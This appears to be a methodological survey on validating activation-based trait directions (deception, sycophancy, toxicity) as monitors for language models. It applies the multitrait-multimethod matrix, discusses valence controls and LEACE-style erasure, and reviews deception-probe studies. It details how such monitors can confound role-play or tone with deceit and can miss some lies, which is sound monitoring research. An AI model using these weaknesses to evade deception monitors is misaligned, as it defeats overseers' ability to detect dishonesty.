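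A better comparison pairs a mildly malicious act with a worse one that involves no malice. One text might describe a spiteful prank, and the other an engineer whose gross negligence kills dozens of people. If human raters consider the negligence worse but the prank scores higher on the evil direction, how bad the acts are cannot explain the difference in scores.

Another option is to define the trait without the word "bad". Flattery sounds objectionable by definition, but Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define it as praise beyond what the situation warrants:

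$$X = \max(0,\; P - W).$$

$P$ is the amount of praise in the reply, and $W$ is the amount warranted, which rises with how good the user's contribution is for someone of their expected ability. Warm praise for solving a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer, so equally pleasant replies can differ in the trait. The resulting score agreed with human labels at an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a language model asked to judge directly.

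People applying the definition still make a value judgement, because they must decide how much praise is warranted. Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately on whether praise was excessive (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and each agreed less with the researchers (0.45 on average). A narrower definition may also omit part of what people mean by the trait, so the direction's name should match the narrower definition.

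Sometimes even careful editing cannot separate the attributes. Klein tried to change the group mentioned in a comment without changing its toxicity, but both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Replacing the group often changed what the comment claimed, as in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, so Klein left these results out of the main comparison. A correct measure of a trait like evil should respond to moral badness to some extent, so the test is whether malicious texts score higher than equally bad or worse texts without malice.

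## Comparing several traits across several methods of measurement

Suppose a researcher builds deception and sycophancy directions from persona instructions, and the two directions' scores on new texts correlate at 0.75. The model may represent the two traits similarly, or the instructions to play a bad character may have added the same component to both directions. Measuring more traits the same way can't distinguish these explanations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and correlating every measurement with every other. The resulting table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

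### The matrix and its criteria

Campbell and Fiske regard every test as a combination of a trait and a method, since part of any score comes from the method. One of their examples is a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo, which measured the intelligence and effort of 166 people using both peer ratings and objective tests. The table gives the study's correlations and the equivalent comparisons for trait directions.

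| Part of the matrix | What it compares | Mayo's correlations | Equivalent for trait directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | Same trait, same method | 0.85 and 0.84 for peer ratings | Two deception directions from separate halves of the same texts |
| Validity diagonal | Same trait, different methods | 0.46 for intelligence, 0.40 for effort | Deception from persona instructions and from labelled conversations |
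| Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Different traits, same method | 0.66 for peer ratings, 0.10 for tests | Deception and sycophancy, both from persona instructions |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Different traits, different methods | 0.46 and 0.29 | Deception from persona instructions, sycophancy from labelled conversations |

There are four criteria. The first concerns convergent validity and the rest discriminant validity.

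1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each should exceed the correlations that share neither its trait nor its method, in the same row and column.
3. Each should exceed the correlations between that trait and other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should have the same pattern of correlations in every block, even if the general level differs.

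Mayo's data meet the first criterion but not the second, because peer ratings of intelligence predicted measured effort and measured intelligence equally well (0.46 for each). They fail the third criterion only for the peer ratings. Intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66 when peers rated them and at 0.10 when tests measured them, so a halo effect among the raters probably produced much of the apparent link.

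### From people and tests to texts and directions

For trait directions, the traits are behaviours, the methods are ways of eliciting or labelling them, and texts take the place of people. The researcher builds one direction for each combination of trait and method, scores the same held-out texts with every direction, and correlates the scores.

The held-out texts need to vary widely on every trait. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range on one trait lowers all its correlations, and that this is a bigger problem when the range differs between traits. If only a few of the held-out texts are toxic, toxicity will look more distinct than it is.

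The methods should also be as independent as possible. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists, staff and teammate ratings of each trainee's assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate ratings and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. But the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, which may have raised the correlation. Agreement between two deception directions could be raised in a similar way if one judge model filters the persona answers and also labels the natural conversations, because its criteria for deception would influence both directions.

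Method effects occur inside language models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving antonyms. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors from multiple-choice prompts clustered by format, even when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter. A second type, which the paper calls concept vectors, did not cluster by format, so the strength of a method effect can depend on how researchers extract the vector.

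### Why two estimators are hardly two methods

A difference of means and a logistic regression computed from the same activations hardly count as two methods, because they share the texts, the labels and every confound in them. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between these two estimators belongs near the reliability end.

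Many estimators even start from the same difference of means. A common family is

$$\mathbf{v}_\lambda = (\Sigma_W + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each group and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. With a very large $\lambda$, this points along the plain difference of means. With a small one, it gives less weight to directions in which each group is widely spread. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) computes a family of directions in closed form from one set of activations and labels. It notes that logistic regression shares such a direction in principle for suitable data, although with fewer examples than dimensions it tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the groups.

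Suppose sycophantic persona answers differ from ordinary ones by 2 on a number that encodes sycophancy and by 2 on a number that encodes role-play. The difference of means is (2, 2). If the variances within the groups are 1 and 4, the formula with $\lambda = 0$ gives (2, 0.5). Both directions respond to role-play, even though their cosine of 0.86 looks like good convergent validity. A direction from natural conversations without role-play would be (2, 0), and comparing it with the first two would reveal their role-play component.

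Disagreement between estimators is also hard to interpret. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two kinds of vector derived from the same 50 pairs of prompts per trait, so the low cosines between the vectors are not evidence that truthfulness or politeness lacks a coherent representation.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher builds directions for sycophancy, deception and toxicity from persona instructions, and again from natural text that people have labelled. For any two different traits, the cross-method correlation is assumed to be the same whichever method is used for which trait. The validity diagonal is in bold.

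| | Sycophancy, persona | Deception, persona | Toxicity, persona | Sycophancy, natural | Deception, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, persona | 0.75 | | | | |
| Toxicity, persona | 0.68 | 0.72 | | | |
| Sycophancy, natural | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Deception, natural | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| Toxicity, natural | 0.30 | 0.35 | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first criterion is met, since the two methods agree at 0.55 to 0.70 on each trait. The second is also met, most narrowly for deception, where the two methods agree at 0.55, compared with 0.40 between deception and sycophancy across methods.

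The third criterion holds within natural text, where the highest correlation between traits is 0.40, below every value on the validity diagonal. Within persona instructions, five of the six comparisons fail. The validity value for sycophancy (0.60) is lower than its correlations with deception (0.75) and toxicity (0.68), and the value for deception (0.55) is lower than its correlations with sycophancy (0.75) and toxicity (0.72). The value for toxicity (0.70) is slightly higher than its correlation with sycophancy (0.68) but slightly lower than its correlation with deception (0.72).

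The results partly meet the fourth criterion. Sycophancy and toxicity are the least related pair in every block, but the most related pair varies. Under persona instructions it is sycophancy and deception, and in natural text it is deception and toxicity.

The average correlation between different traits is 0.72 within persona instructions, 0.32 within natural text and 0.35 across the two methods. If the model represented the three traits as nearly the same thing, all three averages should be high. Only the average within persona instructions is high, which suggests that the method produces much of that correlation. A researcher who used only persona instructions might have reported one general axis of bad behaviour.

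Unreliable directions could also lower the correlations in natural text, but they cannot explain the whole gap if the persona directions are perfectly reliable and the natural-text directions are all equally unreliable. Under those assumptions, the natural-text directions would need a reliability of about 0.44 for the correction for attenuation to raise 0.32 to 0.72. The same correction would raise the agreement on toxicity from 0.70 to 0.70/√0.44, or about 1.05, which is impossible for a correlation.

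The researcher should therefore prefer the natural-text directions, or rebuild the persona directions with the same role instruction on both sides of each contrast and recompute the matrix.

### General, trait and method components

Three averages from the matrix give a rough breakdown of the scores. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, give formulas that amount to

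$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{general} &= \bar r_{\text{different trait, different method}},\\
\text{trait} &= \bar r_{\text{same trait, different method}} - \text{general},\\
\text{method} &= \bar r_{\text{different trait, same method}} - \text{general}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, the general component is 0.35, the trait component is 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27, and the method component is 0.52 − 0.35 = 0.17. The remaining variance, about a fifth, comes from error and from effects specific to one trait under one method. The method component is the average of two very different values, 0.37 for persona instructions and −0.03 for natural text, so a researcher should report it separately for each method.

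The general component is harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon attributed 61% of its systematic variance to a general factor, 21.5% to the form of the questions and 11.5% to their content. The general factor might have been practical competence or, because both kinds of question were multiple-choice, skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that it cannot be interpreted without more different methods and more independent traits. Likewise, the 0.35 in the example might be an evaluation of good and bad or some artefact that both methods share.

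### Factor models and when they fail

Factor models estimate these components separately for each score. If $s_{tm}$ is the standardised score for trait $t$ by method $m$, a model with all three kinds of factor is

$$s_{tm} = a_{tm}\,G + b_{tm}\,T_t + c_{tm}\,M_m + e_{tm},$$

where $G$ is the general factor, $T_t$ a trait factor, $M_m$ a method factor, $e_{tm}$ the remainder, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the loadings. The classic version, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, has no $G$. It lets the trait factors correlate with one another instead, and the method factors likewise.

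Three traits and two methods are too few to estimate either version of the model. They give 15 correlations, but the classic model has 16 unknowns: six trait loadings, six method loadings, three correlations between traits and one between methods. The model with a general factor has 18, even if all its factors are uncorrelated. Adding a third method raises the number of correlations to 36, while the classic model then has 24 unknowns and the model with a general factor has 27.

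Simplifying the model can produce impossible results, such as a negative variance. Suppose each trait in the worked example has the same loading under both methods. The toxicity trait then accounts for 70% of the variance in the persona toxicity score, because the two toxicity scores correlate at 0.70. The correlations within the persona block exceed the matching cross-method ones by 0.35, 0.38 and 0.37. To explain these excesses, a single method factor would have to account for another 40% of the variance in the persona toxicity score. The trait and the method factor would together account for 110%, leaving a variance of −0.10 for the remainder.

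According to Marsh and colleagues, the classic model often fails in this way, or its estimation does not converge. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model. The alternatives restrict the method effects. One makes the method factors uncorrelated, and another replaces them with correlations between the remainders of scores that share a method. A third omits one method factor, which would suit a researcher who treats labelled natural text as the standard and wants to know how persona instructions differ from it. Experts disagree on which is best. All these models assume that trait and method effects add together, so they would miss an effect such as persona instructions distorting sycophancy much more than toxicity.

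### What the extended framework adds

Marsh and colleagues return to the original criteria and make three changes. First, they measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, preferably three or more, and use a factor model to estimate correlations free of measurement error. This simpler model has no separate method factors and rarely fails. For trait directions, the indicators could be three directions built from separate sets of texts. Second, they turn each criterion into a statistical test, with a standard error for the difference between two correlations or two averages. Third, they treat methods the same way as traits, because a method may be interesting in itself. For example, a component that persona instructions add to every direction might reflect how the model represents playing a character.

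They also test whether the average correlation between traits is the same for each method. They measure the fourth criterion by correlating the pattern of trait relations under one method with the pattern under another. This correlation is 0.78 in the worked example, but it rests on only three pairs of traits, whereas five traits would give ten pairs.

Their demonstration measures five characteristics of 18,047 school students, including interest and self-confidence, in each of five academic subjects. The subjects take the place of methods. The average correlation was 0.43 for the same characteristic in different subjects, 0.39 for different characteristics in the same subject, and 0.15 when both differed. These averages meet the second criterion by 0.28 and the third by only 0.04.

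However, a set of methods can meet the third criterion on average even when one of them fails it. In the worked example, the average agreement between methods (0.62) exceeds the average correlation within methods (0.52) by 0.10. When each method is tested separately, natural text passes by 0.30, but persona instructions fail by 0.10.

### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody appears to have published a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for trait directions. Campbell and Fiske found such matrices rare in psychology too. Most studies measured several traits with one method or one trait with two methods, and they warn that either design can mislead. In one study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but at only 0.08 and 0.19 when one was measured by interview and the other by checklist. The interview result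 alone could suggest a general attitude to authority. Interview and checklist measures of attitudes to bosses correlated at −0.10.

Most work on trait directions either compares several traits using one method or studies one trait using several methods. *The Assistant Axis* built vectors for 240 traits, all from contrasting system prompts, and the cosines in *PERSONA* also come from a single method. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) used one method to compare sycophancy with the six broad traits of a standard personality model, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. In its preliminary results, sycophancy was closest to extraversion and also overlapped with honesty-humility. Other studies keep the trait fixed and vary the method. For instance, Moskvoretskii and colleagues built a direction for evil from descriptions, dialogues and narratives.

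Scherbakov and colleagues' thousand story directions come closest to a full matrix, if each of the two models that wrote the stories counts as a method. The warmth and empathy directions were more similar to each other than directions for the same concept typically were across the two writers, so this pair probably fails the third criterion. However, the two writers are not very different methods, because both wrote matched stories about the same pairs of opposites.

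Full matrices do exist for what models write. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play 75 fictional characters and public figures. They measured six facets of personality with a questionnaire, choices in 30 scenarios, and open answers scored by another model. They ran 360 tests, covering each facet with each pair of methods, for four models and five ways of describing the characters.

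| Criterion | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Agreement between methods is above zero | 99% |
| It exceeds correlations between different facets across methods | 79% |
| It exceeds correlations between different facets within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination met the second criterion in 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. If a response style had moved all six facets together, they would have failed far more often. But the same model produced all three sets of answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's general style may account for part of the agreement.

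*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a much worse matrix for two automatic ways of scoring psychological traits in text. The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper suggests that the methods produce different absolute values, but correlations don't depend on those. It also takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them. Random scores would give the same low correlations, so they are little evidence of this unless the two methods also agree on the same trait.

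When two methods of measuring a trait fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is quite plausible for sycophancy, because persona instructions may mostly elicit flattery, while labelled conversations may mostly contain agreement with false claims.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising the evaluation of model outputs as a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The rows are alignment, pluralism and robustness. The columns are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a persona. The proposal is a useful reminder to vary the prompt before drawing conclusions about a model, but it reports no correlations. Its cells hold different quantities, such as a distance in one and a coverage rate in another, so one cannot apply Campbell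 and Fiske's criteria until someone measures those quantities across many models or topics. The paper also describes its three dimensions as orthogonal, although the matrix is supposed to test whether they are.

### A minimum design

A matrix needs at least two traits and two methods, though Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three of each. Testing whether trait directions mostly measure good versus bad also requires neutral and positive traits, because an axis of badness and an artefact of role-play would both produce high correlations among bad traits. Seven traits would be enough for a first study.

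| Traits | Reason to include them | What a single good-versus-bad axis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, deception, toxicity | The monitors under test | High correlations with one another |
| Formality, dramatic style | Neutral traits that reveal effects of style and role-play | Correlations near zero with all the others |
| Empathy, diligence | One social and one intellectual merit | Strongly negative correlations with the bad traits, positive with each other |

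If dramatic style correlates with deception under persona instructions but not in natural text, role-play or style explains the correlation better than badness does. Empathy is a particularly good test for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that higher sycophancy ratings were associated with higher ratings of empathy and agreeableness. A sycophancy direction that matches those ratings should therefore correlate positively with empathy, but if there is only a single good-versus-bad axis, the correlation should be negative. Because some correlations will be negative, the second and third criteria should compare absolute values.

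Three suitable methods are persona instructions, matched stories, and natural conversations that people have labelled. One model should write the stories and another should judge the persona answers. Human ratings of the test texts would make a valuable fourth method because they do not depend on activations. A judge model is a weaker substitute for human raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard because judge models may share biases with the models they rate.

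Seven traits and three methods make 21 combinations. Each combination needs three directions, built from separate sets of 64 texts per side. That takes 384 texts per combination and 8,064 for the whole study. Of these, 2,688 are labelled conversations, which will probably be the main expense. Dropping dramatic style and diligence reduces the study to 5,760 texts, including 1,920 labelled conversations. The results of Scherbakov and colleagues imply a reliability of about 0.85 for directions from 64 stories per side. Natural conversations vary more than stories, so they may need larger sets.

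The test texts are in addition to these. Marsh and colleagues adopt a minimum of 200 people for a study of their kind. With 200 independent texts, a correlation of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.05, and with 500 it is about 0.03. Four versions of one scenario are not independent, so 500 scenarios are a better target than 500 texts. Even with 500 scenarios, the difference between correlations of 0.70 and 0.72 would be within the margin of error.

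## Testing what a trait direction adds once valence is removed

A deception score that correlates with valence may still carry information about deceit that a valence score lacks. One test is to predict deception labels from the valence score alone, then add the deception score and see how much the prediction improves. Another is to project the valence direction out of the deception direction and test what is left. Either way, the researcher must first choose whether "valence" means emotional tone, moral worth or the model's preference.

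### Adding the trait score to a valence score

Let $Y$ be the label (1 for a lie, 0 for a truth), $V$ a valence score and $T$ the trait score. The researcher fits a regression of $Y$ on $V$, then one on both $V$ and $T$. The gain in explained variance is the square of the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the label and the part of the trait score that valence cannot predict:

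$$sr = \frac{r_{TY} - r_{VY}\,r_{TV}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{TV}^2}}, \qquad \Delta R^2 = sr^2.$$

Suppose a deception score correlates with the label at 0.70, a score for emotional tone correlates with it at 0.60, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.80. Tone alone explains 36% of the variance in the labels. The semipartial correlation between the deception score and the label, with tone removed from the deception score, is (0.70 − 0.48)/0.60, or 0.37. Its square is 0.13, so adding the deception score raises the variance explained by 13 percentage points, to 49%.

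Adding a predictor to a regression never lowers the variance it explains in the data used to fit it, even if the predictor is useless. Researchers should therefore fit the regressions with and without the trait direction on one set of texts and compare them on another. For a monitor, the gain in AUROC on new texts is a more useful measure than the gain in explained variance.

### Projecting valence out of the trait direction

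If $\mathbf{t}$ is the trait direction and $\mathbf{v}$ the valence direction, both of length 1, the residual direction is

$$\mathbf{t}_\perp = \mathbf{t} - (\mathbf{t}^{\top}\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The researcher scores new texts with $\mathbf{t}_\perp$ and calculates the AUROC again.

This makes the two directions perpendicular, but their scores may still correlate. The regression also subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ from $\mathbf{t}$, but it chooses the multiple that makes the scores uncorrelated:

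$$\mathbf{t}_{\text{res}} = \mathbf{t} - \frac{\mathbf{t}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose $\mathbf{v}$ is (1, 0), $\mathbf{t}$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the two numbers in the activation each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. Projection leaves (0, 0.8), whose scores still correlate with valence at 0.5. The regression leaves (−0.4, 0.8), whose scores do not correlate with valence at all. Anyone who uses projection should therefore check how the residual scores correlate with valence on the test texts.

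Subtracting one trait direction from another can make the result more specific. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed a politeness direction from a happiness direction. The resulting direction's AUROC for happiness rose from 0.912 to 0.988, while its AUROC for politeness fell from 0.793 to 0.560, which is close to chance.

### How an imperfect control creates a false gain

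The gain of 0.13 is calculated as if the tone score measured tone without error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for a noisy measure can leave a spurious correlation. Its example is that on hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In 120 simulated days, ice cream sales and drownings correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a spurious but statistically significant correlation 92% of the time.

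The ratings capture only part of the effect of temperature, and the regression attributes some of the rest to ice cream. A deception score can appear to add information for the same reason. Suppose the score measures only tone, and does so perfectly, and that tone correlates with the lie labels at 0.70. The control is a second tone score with a reliability of 0.70, so it correlates with the labels at 0.59 and with the "deception" score at 0.84. The "deception" score then appears to add 0.15 to the explained variance. These figures are very close to those in the worked example, although this score detects no deceit.

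If the control has reliability $\alpha$ and its errors are unrelated to the trait score and the label, the corrected gain is

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{\left(r_{TY} - r_{VY}\,r_{TV}/\alpha\right)^2}{1 - r_{TV}^2/\alpha}.$$

For the correlations of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the result depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| Reliability of the tone score | Gain from adding the deception score |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.134 |
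| 0.90 | 0.096 |
| 0.80 | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | 0.002 |

At a reliability of 0.65, the formula gives -0.096, so a higher deception score would predict fewer lies. A researcher who knows only that the reliability is between 0.65 and 0.80 therefore cannot tell whether the deception score adds anything.

Adding texts makes a false positive more likely, because the bias stays the same size while the standard error shrinks. With 30,000 observations and underlying correlations of only 0.2, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 76% at a reliability of 0.4 and 25% at 0.8, instead of the intended 5%. Language models can easily score tens of thousands of texts, so a statistically significant gain is weak evidence by itself.

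Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several measures of a construct to estimate it without measurement error. To test a trait direction, the measures could be three or more valence directions built from different texts by different methods. If all of them are built the same way, the estimated reliability will probably be too high. Radwan and colleagues reworded the stories used to build their emotional-tone axis, and scores from the different wordings correlated above 0.93 on average. But the axis correlated at only about 0.5 with human ratings of how pleasant sentences are. An axis like this is consistent as a control but misses much of what people mean by tone, so the regression should also include human ratings.

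The correction can also be too strong. The trait and valence scores come from the same activations, so something irrelevant, such as an unusual topic, may raise both. This inflates their correlation and tends to make the corrected gain too small.

### Removing one direction does not remove valence

Another weakness of projection is that valence may not lie along a single direction. Radwan and colleagues tested this directly in Qwen3-4B, as part of a study mainly about brain recordings. They wrote one short story for each of nine emotional states, including anger, tenderness and a neutral state, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged the activations for each emotion at the next-to-last layer and took the first principal component of the nine centred averages as the valence axis.

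Without any sentiment labels, this axis separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.832. A classifier trained on the full activations reached 0.909, and a new one trained after the researchers projected out the axis reached 0.907. This drop of 0.002 was tiny, though clearly larger than the drop from removing random directions. The axis therefore summarizes sentiment well, but nearly all the information it contributes is also available elsewhere in the activations. The paper's supervised classifiers range from 0.837 to 0.951 on this dataset, so comparing the scores before and after removal is more informative than either score alone.

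*Nine Emotion Centroids*, a later paper by Radwan alone, reports a result that seems to contradict this, but it shows only that the sentiment classifier it used depended on a valence axis. Radwan removed that axis at every layer and every token, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points on average. The classifier was trained on unaltered activations and Radwan did not retrain it, so the sentiment information may still have been present.

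Part of the drop may come from a shift in the classifier's output rather than lost information. If most texts score well above zero on the axis, removing it shifts the output the same way for nearly all of them, and a fixed threshold may then put almost every text in one class. Qwen3-8B's fall to 50.5% accuracy is consistent with this. Removing random directions would not reveal the problem, because texts usually score near zero on them. Reporting AUROC as well as accuracy would help, since a uniform shift does not affect AUROC.

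A new deception probe trained on the projected activations can pick up valence from the directions that remain, just as the new sentiment classifier did. A fixed residual direction cannot adapt this way, but it may have contained some of that remaining valence from the start. In either case, researchers can check directly by correlating the final score with valence labels, separately among lies and among truths.

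Removing several valence directions at once removes more of a trait direction than removing just one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of a sentiment direction's squared length that lies within a subspace spanned by emotion directions. Applying the same measure to a deception direction would show in advance how much of it the removal will delete.

### LEACE and other stronger erasers

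Concept erasure methods aim to make a labelled property undetectable. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure and proved that, under the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier does no better than a constant guess if and only if the texts with each label have the same average activation. Once valence is erased in this way, any linear score has the same average for good texts as for bad ones.

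For two groups whose averages differ by $\mathbf{d}$, the method replaces each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d}}\;\mathbf{d},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall average. Applied to the difference $\mathbf{d}$ itself, the subtraction leaves nothing, so the two averages coincide. Among all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

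An ordinary projection gives the same guarantee if it removes exactly $\mathbf{d}$, measured on the same labelled texts. The nine-emotion axis was computed from other texts and had a different direction, so positive and negative film reviews still had different average activations after its removal. Much of the advantage of erasure therefore comes from using the right labels, and the rest comes from changing the activations less.

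The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the texts used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting samples. A few hundred texts will not be enough for 4,096-dimensional activations.

| Method | What it removes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of a ready-made valence axis | Whatever lies along that axis | A retrained classifier may find valence elsewhere |
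| LEACE | The difference between the average good and bad activations | Valence may remain detectable among lies or among truths |
| SPLINCE | The same difference, while preserving the covariance with the trait label | The same as for LEACE |
| RLACE | A limited number of directions, chosen to defeat a linear classifier that tries to recover valence | Nonlinear classifiers may still recover valence |
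| Task-conditional LEACE | The good–bad difference among lies and the one among truths | Needs labels for both valence and the trait |

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a contest with a classifier. The last method, proposed by He and colleagues, addresses the opposite danger of removing too much.

### Removing part of the trait itself

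Suppose 80% of the cruel texts in a dataset are lies, but only 20% of the kind ones. A perfect deception score would then have a higher average for cruel texts, simply because more of them are lies. LEACE forbids any such difference. If lies still score 1 point above truths after the erasure, within kind texts and within cruel ones, the averages must look like this:

| | Kind | Cruel |
|---|---|---|
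| Lie | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Truth | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Kind and cruel texts now both average 0.2, as the guarantee requires, but the erasure lowered every cruel text's score by 0.6 to make them match. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the average kind lie and miss the average cruel one, even though the cruel lie is probably more important to catch.

He and colleagues prove more generally that when an attribute and the task label are associated, no linear score can satisfy the global guarantee, distinguish the task classes and be free of the attribute within each class. They also give a formula for the effect on performance when scores are normally distributed. If lies and truths are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92 without the push. With the association in the table, it falls to 0.71 for cruel lies against kind truths and rises to 0.99 for kind lies against cruel truths.

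They tested this on image embeddings, not language models. In one chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the diagnosis, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the tube was not much easier to detect than after ordinary LEACE.

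A crossed set with equal numbers of texts in all four cells is best for fitting an eraser, because deception and cruelty are unrelated in it, which avoids the forced shift. Even on such a set, ordinary LEACE can leave some valence behind if cruelty changes the activations differently in lies and in truths.

Balanced texts cannot help with traits such as evil, which are bad by definition. Removing moral worth from an evil direction should remove most of what makes it evil, so a gain near zero would be weak evidence against it. Removing emotional tone is still a fair test. That test is less clearly fair for toxicity, because an insult is unpleasant partly because it is an insult, so controlling for tone removes some of the trait's effect along with the confound. For deception, both tone and moral worth are reasonable controls, because some lies are kind.

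### Shared persona coordinates and targeted deception probes

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, which mostly studied a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, found that keeping the shared component can improve detection. If that component were only a nuisance, removing it should improve detection instead.

1. The model answered questions as 8 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, 7 honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and a default assistant. A separate set contrasted characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man with a critic and a sceptic.
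2. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, subtracted the mean over characters and took the first three principal components.
3. They projected labelled answers from one dataset onto these components and trained a classifier on the resulting three numbers.
4. They tested it on other datasets and compared it with a classifier trained on the full activations.

The three persona coordinates improved detection in most cases where the training and test answers came from different datasets, but sometimes worsened it when they came from the same dataset. A subspace built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also improved many transfers between the two behaviours, especially where the full-activation classifier had done badly. Some test sets were very small, though. With 22 answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1.

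Natarajan and colleagues argue for what looks like the opposite approach, in which organisations choose probes for the particular types of deception they worry about. In Gemma 2 9B, they compared a generic probe with type-specific probes, such as those for concealment or overt lies, on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689 for the generic probe, 0.721 for the best single probe chosen on separate validation data, and 0.797 when they used the best type-specific probe for each dataset.

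The last figure overstates practical performance, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on it. Two further tests show that luck does not explain the whole gain. The best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each covered one type of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of 16 types, compared with 3 by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12. But many probes did well on several of these datasets, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes partly measure a shared signal of deceptive intent.

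| | Persona coordinates | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|
| What the study varied | Three coordinates or the full activations | The type of deception named in the instructions |
| Training data | Labelled answers from one dataset | Factual statements after honest or dishonest instructions |
| Test data | Deception and sycophancy datasets, mostly different from the training data | Ten deception datasets |
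| Main gain | Transfer to unfamiliar data | Detection when the probe suits the data |

The two results are compatible. If a deception direction has a shared and a specific component, the shared one should transfer to unfamiliar data, and the specific one should help when the developer knows what to look for. The drop in performance within datasets in the persona study fits this account, since three coordinates discard detail that helps on familiar data. The results would conflict if the two studies ranked the same detectors differently on the same training and test data, but neither study ran the other's comparison. A developer could use persona coordinates for broad coverage and add targeted probes for known threats.

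Neither study shows that the shared component measures deception. A detector of harmful characters in general would also transfer between deception and sycophancy if the negative examples were mostly benign. A researcher could test for this by scoring honest but cruel answers with the persona coordinates. A second test would be to enter those coordinates into a regression first, then measure how much a targeted probe's score adds, correcting for error in the coordinates.

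### Differential prediction

A deception score should predict deception better than it predicts toxicity. Psychologists call this comparison differential prediction. It complements the test for added information because it needs no valence score, which avoids the problem of an unreliable control. A deception score can also pass while predicting toxicity to some extent, as it should if lies are often toxic too.

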